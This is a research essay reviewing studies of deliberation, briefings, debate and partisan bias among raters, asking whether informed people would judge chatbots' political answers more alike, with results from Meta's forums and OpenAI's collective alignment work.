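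Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had less to learn about airport expansion than about revenue sharing. In the year before the event, the main local newspaper published 74 articles about airport expansion and only seven that mentioned revenue sharing. If this explanation is right, deliberation should change opinions about abortion or gun control, which Americans have argued over for decades, less than opinions about obscure policies. America in One Room is a partial counterexample, since opinions on immigration changed a lot.

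People also learned facts in the New Haven sessions. Among those who discussed revenue sharing first, the share of correct answers about it rose from 24 to 64 percent. It rose only from 27 to 34 percent among those who had not yet discussed it, although they had received the same document. The experiment therefore compares sending people a briefing with holding a structured session of discussion and expert answers, and it can't show whether the discussion or the learning mattered more.

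A larger experiment in Tanzania comes closer to separating the effects of information and discussion. After the country discovered large reserves of natural gas, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed 2,000 adults about how to use the money. One group watched a documentary about gas policy. Another watched it and then spent two days discussing the options in small groups and questioning experts. Both groups improved about equally on a knowledge test, but only the group that deliberated changed its opinions. Its members became much less keen on paying gas revenue directly to households, for example, and more supportive of independent oversight. Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017), in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*, found no change among people in the same communities who had not taken part.

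This is good evidence that facts alone may not be enough to change opinions, although the deliberating group also heard arguments from experts, which a test of factual knowledge wouldn't capture. It suggests that in the approval test, a briefing without discussion could leave raters' policy opinions roughly unchanged. Their ratings might still change, like those of the two imagined raters who read a briefing on the minimum wage, but experiments on policy opinions can't measure that.

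### Drifting together or changing places

When a group's average opinion shifts, it could be because everyone has drifted the same way or because individuals have responded differently to the arguments. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, distinguish these cases by looking at the order of opinions. They take every pair of participants and check whether the person who was more favourable to a proposal before the event is still the more favourable one afterwards. The result is a number called Kendall's τ:

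τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

τ is 1 if everyone moves by the same amount, however large, and falls as more people change places relative to one another. Goyal and colleagues calculated τ for two large online Deliberative Polls organised with Meta, one on the metaverse in 2022 and one on generative AI in 2023. τ was lower among participants than in the control group on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second.

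The effect is consistent but small. In the first poll, the median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group, so about 62 percent of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with about 65 percent in the control group, which only answered the survey twice. Most of the reshuffling would have happened anyway, because people don't give the same answer each time. Deliberation also didn't reliably produce agreement. In the first poll, participants' opinions became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with two in the control group.

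Goyal and colleagues take the extra reshuffling as a sign that people were reconsidering their views and not simply conforming. But conformity could also explain it, because participants talked in separate rooms and the reshuffling is measured across the whole sample. If each room had conformed to its own most persuasive members, some rooms would have moved up and others down, which would have changed the order.

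The researchers also studied discussions at a third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions, using a language model to rate 6,232 statements. In rooms where the average statement was one point more supportive of a proposal on a 0-to-2 scale, average opinion moved 1.6 points further in favour on the 0-to-10 scale. Even among people who had said nothing about the proposal, the corresponding shift was 1.2 points. The link was stronger in rooms where speakers justified their positions more, but new ideas made no detectable difference to it.

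These are correlations, so the briefing might have changed people's opinions before it changed their statements. The measure of justification also counts examples and anecdotes, so it doesn't separate sound reasons from moving stories.

### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

Researchers can also estimate what people would think if informed without informing anyone. Larry Bartels did this for presidential votes in 1996, Scott Althaus for policy opinions in 1998, and Martin Gilens in 2001 looked at knowledge of facts about particular policies. The method needs a survey that records people's opinions, their personal characteristics and how much they know about politics. In a simplified form, the researcher fits an equation such as

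support = *a* + *bx* + *k*(*c* + *dx*)

where *x* stands for characteristics such as age, income and party, and *k* is knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1. The part in brackets lets knowledge affect different kinds of people differently. The researcher then sets *k* to 1 for everyone, leaves their other characteristics alone and recalculates the average.

Suppose 80 percent of low-paid renters who know little about politics support a $15 minimum wage, but only 70 percent of those who know a lot do. The method assumes that 70 percent of all low-paid renters would support it if they knew a lot about politics. It repeats this step for every other group and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the population.

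This method is much cheaper than a Deliberative Poll because participants don't have to travel. It also uses no briefing that someone could slant. Researchers could apply it to approval scores too by adding a short quiz to a survey like PARETO.

The main weakness is that people who know a lot about politics differ from those who know little in ways a survey may not record. They may be more interested in politics, have more political friends or trust different news sources. If one of these differences explains why well-informed renters are less supportive, teaching the other renters the same facts would not bring their support down to 70 percent. Better-informed people may also have learned mainly the facts that suit their side, as the Danes did before their weekend.

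The Tanzanian experiment adds to this doubt because participants learned the facts but kept their opinions. It doesn't refute the method, since watching one documentary is much less exposure than following the news for years. But a Deliberative Poll at least lets researchers observe people whose information has actually changed.

### Who attends, and who influences them

Organisers of a Deliberative Poll invite a random sample, but attendance is voluntary. In New Haven, 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed attended. About a third of those who attended had been to graduate school, compared with 22 percent of those who did not. Fishkin and Luskin reply that participants across their polls have been only a little older, better educated and more interested than the rest of the sample. Because people who don't attend also answer the first survey, researchers can at least measure these differences.

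People who give up a weekend to discuss politics with strangers may be unusually willing to change their minds, and a survey might miss this. The 2024 follow-up by Fishkin and colleagues provides some reassurance about the 2019 event. Before the event, participants were about as likely as the control group to say that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons and were thinking clearly.

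Another objection is that people yield to the group. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, because members hear more arguments for the majority view and want to fit in. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers, which found that about as many reported a rise in polarisation after deliberation as a fall. Defenders of the Deliberative Poll point to its design, in which moderators raise arguments from both sides and participants give their final opinions in private. Fishkin and Luskin found that about half of the small groups became more extreme, whereas Sunstein's theory predicts that most would.

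The Tanzanian experiment tested for group pressure more directly. Sandefur and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so the initial majority opinion differed between groups by chance. Members did not move towards their group's initial majority, or towards the views of the men or of any social class in it. This result is stronger evidence than the correlations from the college discussions, though it comes from one country and one subject on which party loyalties may have been weak.

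Organisers could also influence the result, since they choose the proposals, the experts and the moderators. The moderators seem to be less of a worry than the proposals and experts. In Tanzania, opinions did not move towards those of the randomly assigned group leaders. In Dallas, more than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

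A slanted briefing is harder to rule out. A control group can't reveal one, because a fair briefing and an unfair one would both make participants differ from people who had read neither. Asking participants would not help much, as they may not know what the briefing left out. In Dallas, opinions moved left on immigration and right on the economy, which does not suggest a consistent political slant, but the choice of evidence could still have contributed to each shift. Independent replications would help, because Fishkin, who holds the trademark on Deliberative Polling, is an author of most of these studies.

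## Do people want different things from chatbots after deliberating?

Some Deliberative Polls have asked how AI systems should behave, so they are more relevant to the approval test than polls on refugees or the minimum wage. Meta has sponsored several under the name Community Forums. The October 2023 forum asked what principles should guide chatbots' conversations with users.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, 393 of them American. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 4,000 people in each country and asked who would like to take part. The organisers invited most of the interested people and assigned the rest to a control group, in which 1,108 people finished, about 240 of them American. Everyone in both groups had therefore shown interest in taking part, although only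 41 percent of the invited Americans attended.

Each country's participants deliberated separately, by video, over one weekend. An advisory committee vetted the briefing on 38 proposals. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers and prompting people who had not spoken.

### What changed among the Americans

After the weekend, more Americans wanted chatbots to draw on perspectives from the user's local organisations, unless these conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups. Support for this rose from 50.2 to 63.3 percent. Support for using perspectives from the country where the chatbot was made rose from 44.6 to 57.7 percent.

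The share of participants who wanted every reply to remind them that they are talking to a bot also fell, from 33.6 to 19 percent. Support rose for occasional reminders, from 27 to 37 percent, and for a single notice at registration, from 30 to 39 percent.

To see how much of this was due to deliberation, Chang and colleagues compare the changes in average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the changes in the control group. The table shows the American results for six proposals.

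| A chatbot should... | Support | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user doesn't know | 44% → 34% | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 | Yes |
| Cite only peer-reviewed science or major press outlets | 57% → 65% | +0.35 | −0.20 | +0.55 | Yes |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 67% → 78% | +0.52 | +0.01 | +0.51 | Yes |
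| Use national organisations' perspectives, with the human rights exception | 51% → 62% | +0.36 | −0.08 | +0.44 | No |
| Use perspectives from the country where it was made | 45% → 58% | +0.43 | +0.01 | +0.42 | No |
| Use local organisations' perspectives, with the human rights exception | 50% → 63% | +0.32 | +0.05 | +0.27 | No |

The difference was statistically significant on only four of the 36 questions that Chang and colleagues compared: the first three in the table and the one about reminders. The change on reminders can therefore be attributed to deliberation, but the greater support for local or home-country perspectives can't be attributed to it with any confidence.

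It may still have contributed to those two. The American control group's answers to both questions hardly changed, and with a control group of 240, an effect of this size could easily miss statistical significance. Both effects were slightly larger and statistically significant in Germany, but slightly negative in Brazil.

The forum may not account for all of the significant changes. The control group also turned against the secret use of past conversations, so more than a third of the participants' change might have happened without the forum. And 36 comparisons will produce about two significant results by chance. But across the four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons were significant, compared with the seven or so expected by chance, so the forum clearly changed some opinions.

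The result on reminders is less reliable than it looks. It was the only question on which the American participants and controls differed significantly before the event. The participants began more in favour of frequent reminders, then moved towards the control group's position. If their initial preference was partly due to chance, some of that move would have happened without the event. The scoring is also odd, because the published averages match the percentages if the four options count as 1 to 4 and "don't know" counts as 5, which places it beyond wanting no reminders at all. Few people chose "don't know", so the distortion is small.

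Support can also rise without anyone changing sides. The share of Americans answering "don't know" fell on nearly every proposal for which Chang and colleagues report it. Support for having a chatbot with an entertaining personality refuse questions on other subjects rose by 16 points, while "don't know" answers fell by 11. Some of the gains on other proposals probably came from people who had no opinion before.

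A separate experiment gives more reason to think that the American shifts were not just noise. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six AI models. Most participants discussed proposals from earlier Deliberative Polls, including Meta's, while a control group chatted about travel. Proposals that had gained support at Meta's forum also tended to gain support after a chat on the same topic, and the control group showed no such pattern. Random changes at the forum would not have matched the changes in a different group of people. However, the match is an average over many proposals, so it can't confirm the shift on any single one.

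### Judging rules is different from judging answers

The forum's participants judged general rules, and people may like a rule without liking its results. Someone could support citing only peer-reviewed science and major newspapers, then mark down an answer on the minimum wage for citing a peer-reviewed study that found job losses. The approval test depends on how people judge specific answers, which the forum did not measure.

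Still, support for strict sourcing increased after deliberation, while PARETO's raters, who had no briefing, rarely mentioned evidence when explaining their ratings. Deliberation might lead raters to care more about where an answer's claims come from. To find out, someone would have to show answers with and without sources to people who had deliberated.

The proposals also had little to do with neutrality between political sides. None covers parties or whether a chatbot should give opposing views equal space. Some could conflict with the approval test, which requires one answer that both sides approve. For example, a chatbot that relied on local organisations would probably describe gun control differently in rural Wyoming and in San Francisco.

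The home-country proposal is harder to interpret. Many leading chatbots are American, so American participants may have taken it as a request for American perspectives. That doesn't explain the support in Brazil, which was even higher, at 77 percent after deliberation.

Chang and colleagues break the results down by gender, age, education and chatbot use, but not by political party, which is the most important breakdown for the approval test. Party could matter a great deal for the sourcing proposal, because Americans' trust in major press outlets differs by party. An average rise of 0.35 could combine a large rise among Democrats with a fall among Republicans.

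Hewitt and colleagues found that the changes after chats and the changes after deliberation remained correlated within party groups. They also report that deliberation narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but they don't say whether this figure includes the chatbot proposals, and they don't list each party's ratings of those proposals.

In the report by Chang and colleagues, the closest thing to two sides is chatbot users and non-users. Before the weekend event, American users were about 20 points more in favour of humanlike chatbots than non-users, and 20 to 30 points more in favour of letting people use chatbots however they like. These gaps generally narrowed slightly as both groups changed their views. The age gaps among Americans were just as large, and many remained after the event.

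Participants did not learn everything in the briefing, either. The share of Americans who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up, rose from 34 to 50 percent. The share who knew what kind of data language models learn from rose only from 20 to 24 percent, although the briefing contained the answer. An approval test that counted everyone who received a briefing as informed could therefore include raters who lacked facts relevant to the answer they were judging.

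### Meta's influence

Meta had a commercial interest in the subject, since it offers chatbots and earns money from personalised advertising. It chose the four countries. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped design and run the event, lists Meta as the sponsor. Meta says it develops the educational materials for its forums with Stanford and other outside experts.

The results don't look arranged to benefit Meta. The largest effect of deliberation on Americans was to turn them against the use of their past conversations without their knowledge, which a company that wants to personalise its products is unlikely to have hoped for. But we can't tell from the ratings what participants would have said about proposals that were left out.

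Meta's summary of the forum overstates the effect of deliberation. Broxmeyer's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, written for Meta, reports that deliberation increased agreement with chatbots using past conversations as long as users are informed. Compared with the control group, agreement clearly increased only in Spain, and the difference in the United States was zero. Support for a version that also lets users delete their history increased in Brazil, Spain and the United States.

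Broxmeyer also says that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5 percent on some questions. In Chang and colleagues' published country results, the 20.5-point change is an increase in the share of Germans who could say what a hallucination is. That is a gain in knowledge, and every change of opinion in those tables is smaller.

### Later forums

The next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports a sample of 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, so the forum provides no evidence about differences between American political sides. Participants received background materials and a list of benefits and drawbacks before discussing 19 proposals, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*,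 a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab. They wanted agents to be open about what they were doing and to let users choose what the agents remember, and they preferred agents adapted to their culture or region to standardised ones.

Americans took part again in November 2025, in a forum that Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, received balanced information vetted by academics and non-profit organisations. They favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were warier of using them for medical and financial ones, but safeguards such as requiring the user's final approval made them more open to these uses.

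Participants in both countries again preferred culturally tailored agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted agents to ask users about their culture rather than guess it from their location or language. This preference may not extend to politics, since someone who likes an agent that knows local customs may still object to one that repeats their party's arguments. If it did, people might prefer a chatbot that asks for their views to one that gives everybody the same neutral answer.

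Two other events in late 2025 briefed their participants but did not deal with chatbots' answers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers an October poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups for both. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions in areas such as jobs and housing. In November, Meta held a forum on privacy and wearable devices with 550 people from the United States and India.

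### OpenAI's collection of public views

Unlike the Stanford forums, OpenAI has asked the public about particular answers, but without briefing them first. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might disagree about the best reply. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choice. OpenAI does not mention giving participants balanced information or having them discuss the prompts, so the rankings measure something close to raw approval.

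OpenAI compared these preferences with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. A model ranked the same four answers according to the Spec, and participants, who did not review the document themselves, agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the document.

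Political content was one of the areas where people and the model disagreed most, along with sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is therefore least informative about political answers, which the approval test is meant to judge. It also combines everyone's preferences, so it could be high even if one political side were much less satisfied than the other.

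OpenAI changed the Spec in response, but left out some of the changes that participants' rankings suggested. One reason it gives is that people who judge single answers don't necessarily consider wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. It concludes that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert advice.

OpenAI has published the data, so researchers could recruit two new groups of people, brief only one of them on the issues, and ask both to rank the same answers. They would need to ask everyone's position on each issue first to see whether the briefing moved the two sides' preferences closer together or further apart.

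## Do better-informed raters agree more, or see more bias?

The closest controlled test of informed ratings used news articles, not AI answers. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues paid American crowd workers to rate how misleading 368 articles were, from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). The question covers misleading omissions as well as false statements.

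The researchers randomly assigned each rater to one of three procedures. Some raters opened the article and scored it straight away. Others first searched the web for evidence that supported or challenged the article and submitted the best link they found. The rest read up to four of those links instead of searching: the most popular link among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives and overall. Eighteen people from each political group rated every article under each procedure.

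### What research changed

Resnick and colleagues averaged the liberals' and conservatives' scores separately for each article, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two averages rose and fell in exact step from one article to the next.

The articles came from two collections, one of articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged as possibly needing a fact-check and one of popular stories from mainstream and low-quality news sites. The last three rows of the table show how many lay raters it took to predict a journalist's scores as well as other journalists did.

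| | No research | Own search | Links others found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal–conservative correlation, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| First collection, political articles | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| First collection, other articles | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Second collection | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Lay raters needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| To match two journalists | More than 54 | 8 | 14 |
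| To match three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |

Research brought the two sides closer, especially on the political articles in the first collection, where they had disagreed most. In the second collection, research made almost no difference, so the benefit seems to depend on the kind of article.

Some of the improvement may come from who took part. The search task had harder instructions, and the researchers had to assign 2,185 people to it to get 622 who qualified, compared with 1,530 for the group that did no research. The people who got through may have been more careful to begin with. Everyone who qualified also answered at least two of four questions about politics correctly, so even the raters who did no research knew something about politics.

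A rise in the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' scores also does not guarantee a smaller gap between them, which is what matters for the approval test. If conservatives scored every article exactly one point higher than liberals did, the correlation would be 1, although the two sides never gave an article the same score.

### What averaging can't remove

Resnick and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of how a person arrives at a score:

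judgment = truth + group offset + noise

Truth is the score the article deserves. The group offset is how far a whole group, such as conservative crowd workers, tends to be wrong about that article. Noise is everything peculiar to one rater, including tiredness and distraction. Averaging many ratings removes most of the noise but leaves the offset, because everyone in the group shares it.

The figures for raters who searched fit this model. Ratings from two random raters correlated at only 0.47, while the averages of two random groups of eighteen correlated at 0.94. When one group was all liberal and the other all conservative, the correlation fell to 0.88. This drop is a sign that the two sides had different offsets.

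The correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings rose from 0.82 without research to 0.90 after reading links. A small part of this rise came from individual ratings becoming more consistent, which would have raised the correlation even if the two sides' offsets had stayed the same. The published agreement figures imply that two random groups of eighteen raters would correlate at about 0.93 without research and 0.95 after reading links. That increase is too small to account for the whole rise, so the two sides' offsets must also have moved closer together.

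An offset can come from ignorance or from ideological bias, and the data can't show which. Resnick and colleagues add that some offsets may reflect values or experience, in which case it may be better to show the disagreement than to try to remove it. That possibility matters more for a chatbot's answer on abortion than for a news story about a miracle cure.

### Journalists as a benchmark

The two sides could agree more closely because both had moved towards the same mistake. To check, Resnick and colleagues asked four journalists to rate the same articles. The average score of sixteen lay raters who had searched predicted a journalist's score slightly better than the average of three other journalists did. Even the average of 54 lay raters who hadn't searched predicted it less well than the average of two other journalists.

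However, the journalists are not a neutral standard. They had followed the same procedure as the raters who searched, which may partly explain why those raters' judgments were most like theirs. The journalists' ratings were also closer to the liberals' than to the conservatives'. After searching, three liberals were enough to match one journalist, but it took six conservatives. The liberals may have been better judges, or the journalists may have shared the liberals' bias. Still, searching helped the conservatives more noticeably, since without it even eighteen of them could not match one journalist.

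The researchers paid $0.50 for a rating without research and $1 for one with it. They estimate that matching a single journalist would take eleven raters without research, at $5.50, or four with it, at $4. Their main results suggest that eight raters would be enough without research, which would make the costs equal. The savings from research are clearer at a higher standard. Sixteen raters who do research cost $16 and match three journalists, while 54 who don't cost $27 and fail to match two.

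### When searching misleads

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* that searching made people worse at recognising false stories. They ran five experiments in which Americans judged recent articles that professional fact-checkers also judged. In the first, they encouraged a random subset of the 3,006 participants to search online before answering. This raised the probability of calling a false or misleading article true by 5.7 percentage points, or 19 percent.

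In the second experiment, people judged a false article, searched for information about it, and judged it again. Of those who had first called it false, 17.6 percent switched to calling it true. Only 5.8 percent of those who had first called it true switched to calling it false.

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded participants' search results. Searching increased belief in false articles among people whose results contained at least 10 percent unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. People chose their own search terms, so this comparison is not randomised, but the searches suggest how the problem arises. Searches for a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site 77 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Among searches containing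 "famine", 63 percent of those that also included "engineered" returned unreliable sites, while none of the others did.

Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment. It made people more likely to believe whatever they were checking, but only slightly better at telling true from false. This helps to reconcile the results with those of Resnick and colleagues, because if liberals and conservatives both come to believe the same false story, they agree more even though their beliefs have become less accurate.

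The age of the articles is a less convincing explanation. Resnick and colleagues' raters saw articles weeks or months after publication, when fact-checks were more likely to exist. But Aslett and colleagues repeated their second experiment three to six months later, with the same articles and new participants, and found almost the same effect. Some of Aslett's team had also assembled the second collection in the Resnick study, where research hardly changed agreement between the sides.

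Searching can also reduce belief in falsehoods. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, the average credibility rating that 104 people gave misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they looked for information online. The information people find seems to matter more than whether they search.

### Partisans who know more

The hostile media effect raises the worry that informed people may agree less about whether coverage is fair. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. The coverage dealt largely with Israel's responsibility. On a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), pro-Israeli students rated the coverage 2.9 on average, and pro-Arab students rated it 6.7.

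The two groups also disagreed about what they had watched. Pro-Arab students thought 42 percent of the references to Israel were favourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figure at 16 percent. Each group expected the programmes to turn neutral viewers against its own side. Even after allowing for these different impressions, the researchers found that the groups disagreed about whether the content was fair.

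Students who thought they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side. The correlation between knowledge and perceived hostile bias was 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students. Both correlations are moderate, and the second comes from only 27 people. Vallone and colleagues also gave the students a factual quiz, but they relied on the self-ratings because some of the correct answers were disputed. Quiz scores showed the same pattern, though the evidence was generally weaker.

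This doesn't establish that learning makes partisans see more bias. Nobody gave the students extra knowledge, and those who claimed to know more also tended to be more emotionally involved (a correlation of 0.74). Knowledge predicted perceived bias better than involvement did, though, so it may have a separate effect. Among the neutral students, the more knowledgeable fell midway between the two camps, while the less knowledgeable tended to share the pro-Israeli students' view that the coverage was hostile to Israel.

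Lee Ross, one of the researchers, offered a plausible explanation in the Washington Post, which is that partisans who know more about the history of a conflict find more context missing from the news. Their complaints can be accurate, since thirty-six minutes of television leaves out almost everything about the Middle East, and a 150-word chatbot answer leaves out even more. Two informed people on opposite sides could each point to a real omission that hurts their own side and conclude that the answer favours the other side.

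The effect doesn't always appear. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66 percent said the media had been fair. Most of the rest thought the bias went against their own candidate. But after the election, the researchers showed particular articles to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these people felt strongly about either candidate. People paid a few dollars to rate a chatbot's answer may be more like them than like members of a student group devoted to the Middle East.

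### Reasoning in defence of a side

A briefing could also fail because people judge its evidence by their existing views. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter crime and one suggesting they don't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing and noticed flaws mainly in the other. Both sides then reported that their views had become more extreme.

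People's reports of how their own views have changed are weak evidence that the views did change. In three large survey experiments, Guess and Coppock (2020) found no sign that unwelcome evidence hardens people's opinions. Uneven scrutiny of evidence remains a problem even if nobody becomes more extreme, because two raters can read the same balanced briefing and accept different parts of it.

Dan Kahan and colleagues went further, arguing that people who reason well use this skill to defend their political side. Their experiment asked people to interpret a table of results on gun control. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. In cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. The figures favour gun control, because crime rose in 75 percent of the cities with it and 84 percent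 of those without. A hasty reader who compares only 223 with 107 would blame gun control instead.

In Kahan's data, people who were good with numbers got the correct answer more often than others when it suited their politics, but not when it didn't. The most numerate people were therefore the most politically divided. Later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce this. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) list one successful replication, six failures and three mixed results. They then tested 2,355 people from a representative American panel on gun control and four other issues, and found that numeracy helped people equally whether or not the answer suited them.

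People were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to interpret the table correctly when the result suited their political side, and that gap did not vary with numeracy. This is only indirect evidence about the approval test, because being good with numbers is different from knowing about an issue. It counts against the idea that more capable raters would be more partisan, but it gives no reason to expect them to be less partisan.

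### More bias and better judgement

Informed raters may see more bias and also be better at recognising faults. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, asked 2,380 Americans to flag false or misleading posts in a list of 80 headlines. They scored each person's political motivation by combining dislike of the other party, extremity of opinions and answers to four factual questions about politics, then divided the participants into two halves.

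The more motivated half wrote about twice as many flags, 10,259 compared with 5,305. Their flags were more likely to be on headlines that favoured the other party, but they were also more accurate, with 77 percent on false headlines compared with 61.5 percent for the less motivated half. Both patterns held when the researchers considered political knowledge alone. This is better evidence about knowledge than the students' ratings of their own expertise, although the researchers again did not give anyone information.

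These results make sense if people object most readily to posts that are both false and damaging to their side. Participants flagged such posts most often, followed by false posts that favoured their own side. They flagged true posts much less, even those that favoured their opponents. Partisanship seems to have motivated participants to flag posts, since 31 percent of them flagged none.

Martel and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in the first months of Community Notes, a programme in which users of Twitter, now X, add corrections to posts. Politically extreme users wrote more notes and targeted opponents more often, but their notes were not clearly better or worse than other users'. On a sample of 461 posts, 79 percent of notes matched professional fact-checkers' judgement that the post was misleading. A later version of the paper, *Political motives help rather than hinder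 crowdsourced fact-checking*, reports that politically motivated users also rated content well without harming the system's overall results.

Like Community Notes, the approval test relies on each side to object to unfair treatment. Community Notes users choose which posts to correct, and can ignore those that are only slightly wrong. In an approval survey, researchers assign the answers, so a committed rater has to score good answers as well as bad ones. A habit of looking for faults on the other side may therefore distort the ratings more in a survey.

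### Reading a debate first

Several recent experiments have tested another way to inform raters: two AI models argue opposite sides of a claim before a person judges it. AI safety researchers are interested in this method because it might help people supervise systems that know more than they do. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, half of them with mainstream views about the disease and half of them sceptics. In some sessions, judges could question the two models during a three-round debate. In others, they heard from a single model that argued for a randomly chosen answer, right or wrong.

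Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4 to 60 percent. Hearing only one side was most harmful when the adviser was wrong and the judge had started out right. In those cases, judges kept the correct answer only 49 percent of the time.

The debates raised mainstream judges' accuracy from 64 to 71 percent and sceptics' from 62 to 69 percent, so the small gap between the groups didn't change. We can't tell from these figures whether the groups agreed more often, because two groups can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different claims.

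In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, whereas a single adviser did not improve it. The gain from debate probably overstates the benefit, because the debate group started 10 percentage points below the single-adviser group and finished only 9 points above it.

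Carro and colleagues also had some judges discuss the question in small groups after reading the debate. The discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63 percent before it and 62 percent after. The highest accuracy, 65 percent, came from combining the judges' separate answers in a vote that gave confident judges more weight. The discussions lasted three to ten minutes, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a weekend with moderators and experts. The results do suggest that for factual questions, collecting separate judgements from people who have read both sides may work as well as a brief conversation, at a lower cost.

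### What makes the difference

Differences in how the evidence was selected explain much of the contrast between these results. In the debates, and when raters read other people's links, everyone saw material from more than one camp. In Aslett and colleagues' experiments, people saw whatever their own search terms brought up, and people in the single-adviser sessions heard only one case. People who inform themselves also tend to collect facts that suit them, as the Danish voters did before their Deliberative Poll. But in the death penalty experiment, both sides read the same mixed evidence and still interpreted it differently, so giving raters a balanced selection doesn't ensure that they weigh both cases equally.

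The source of the evidence may matter too, though experimental results differ on how much. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, 2025) found in an experiment with 216 people that openly partisan fact-checkers could correct false beliefs without making anyone hold them more strongly. *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks* (Duke) describes a study in which corrections usually helped, but not enough to overcome partisanship, and corrections from political opponents sometimes strengthened the false belief.

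What raters have to judge also matters. Searching and debate helped on questions with a correct answer, such as whether a claim about a vaccine is true. The students who watched the news from Beirut had to decide how favourable fair coverage of Israel would be, which no fact-checker could settle. So the best evidence that information makes raters agree more comes from factual questions, while the main evidence that informed partisans see more bias comes from a question about fairness. This comparison is the more worrying one for the approval test, because the fairness question is closer to what raters judge in that test.

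Having opponents present seems neither necessary nor sufficient for raters to agree more. Resnick and colleagues' raters worked alone and still moved closer to the other side. Vallone and colleagues' students mostly watched the news in mixed groups of six to twelve and saw opposite biases, though they generally didn't know one another's views. At Deliberative Polls, opponents talked for hours with a moderator, and the parties often moved closer. Part of the benefit of these discussions may come from seeing opponents as members of the same community. Scientific American's *Why Is the Media Biased against Us, Not Them?* describes experiments by Scott Reid in which Republicans and Democrats saw less hostile bias in news coverage if Reid first reminded them that they were Americans. A written briefing could include such a reminder, but it would then do more than inform people.

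### From articles to AI answers

Doing research before rating would probably help raters most in judging an AI answer's factual claims. If a chatbot says that every serious study found job losses after a rise in the minimum wage, a rater can search and find that this is false. Many answers to political questions contain few claims that can be checked this way. The disputes in PARETO are mainly about values, and a rater can't learn from a search how much weight to give a worker's income against an employer's freedom.

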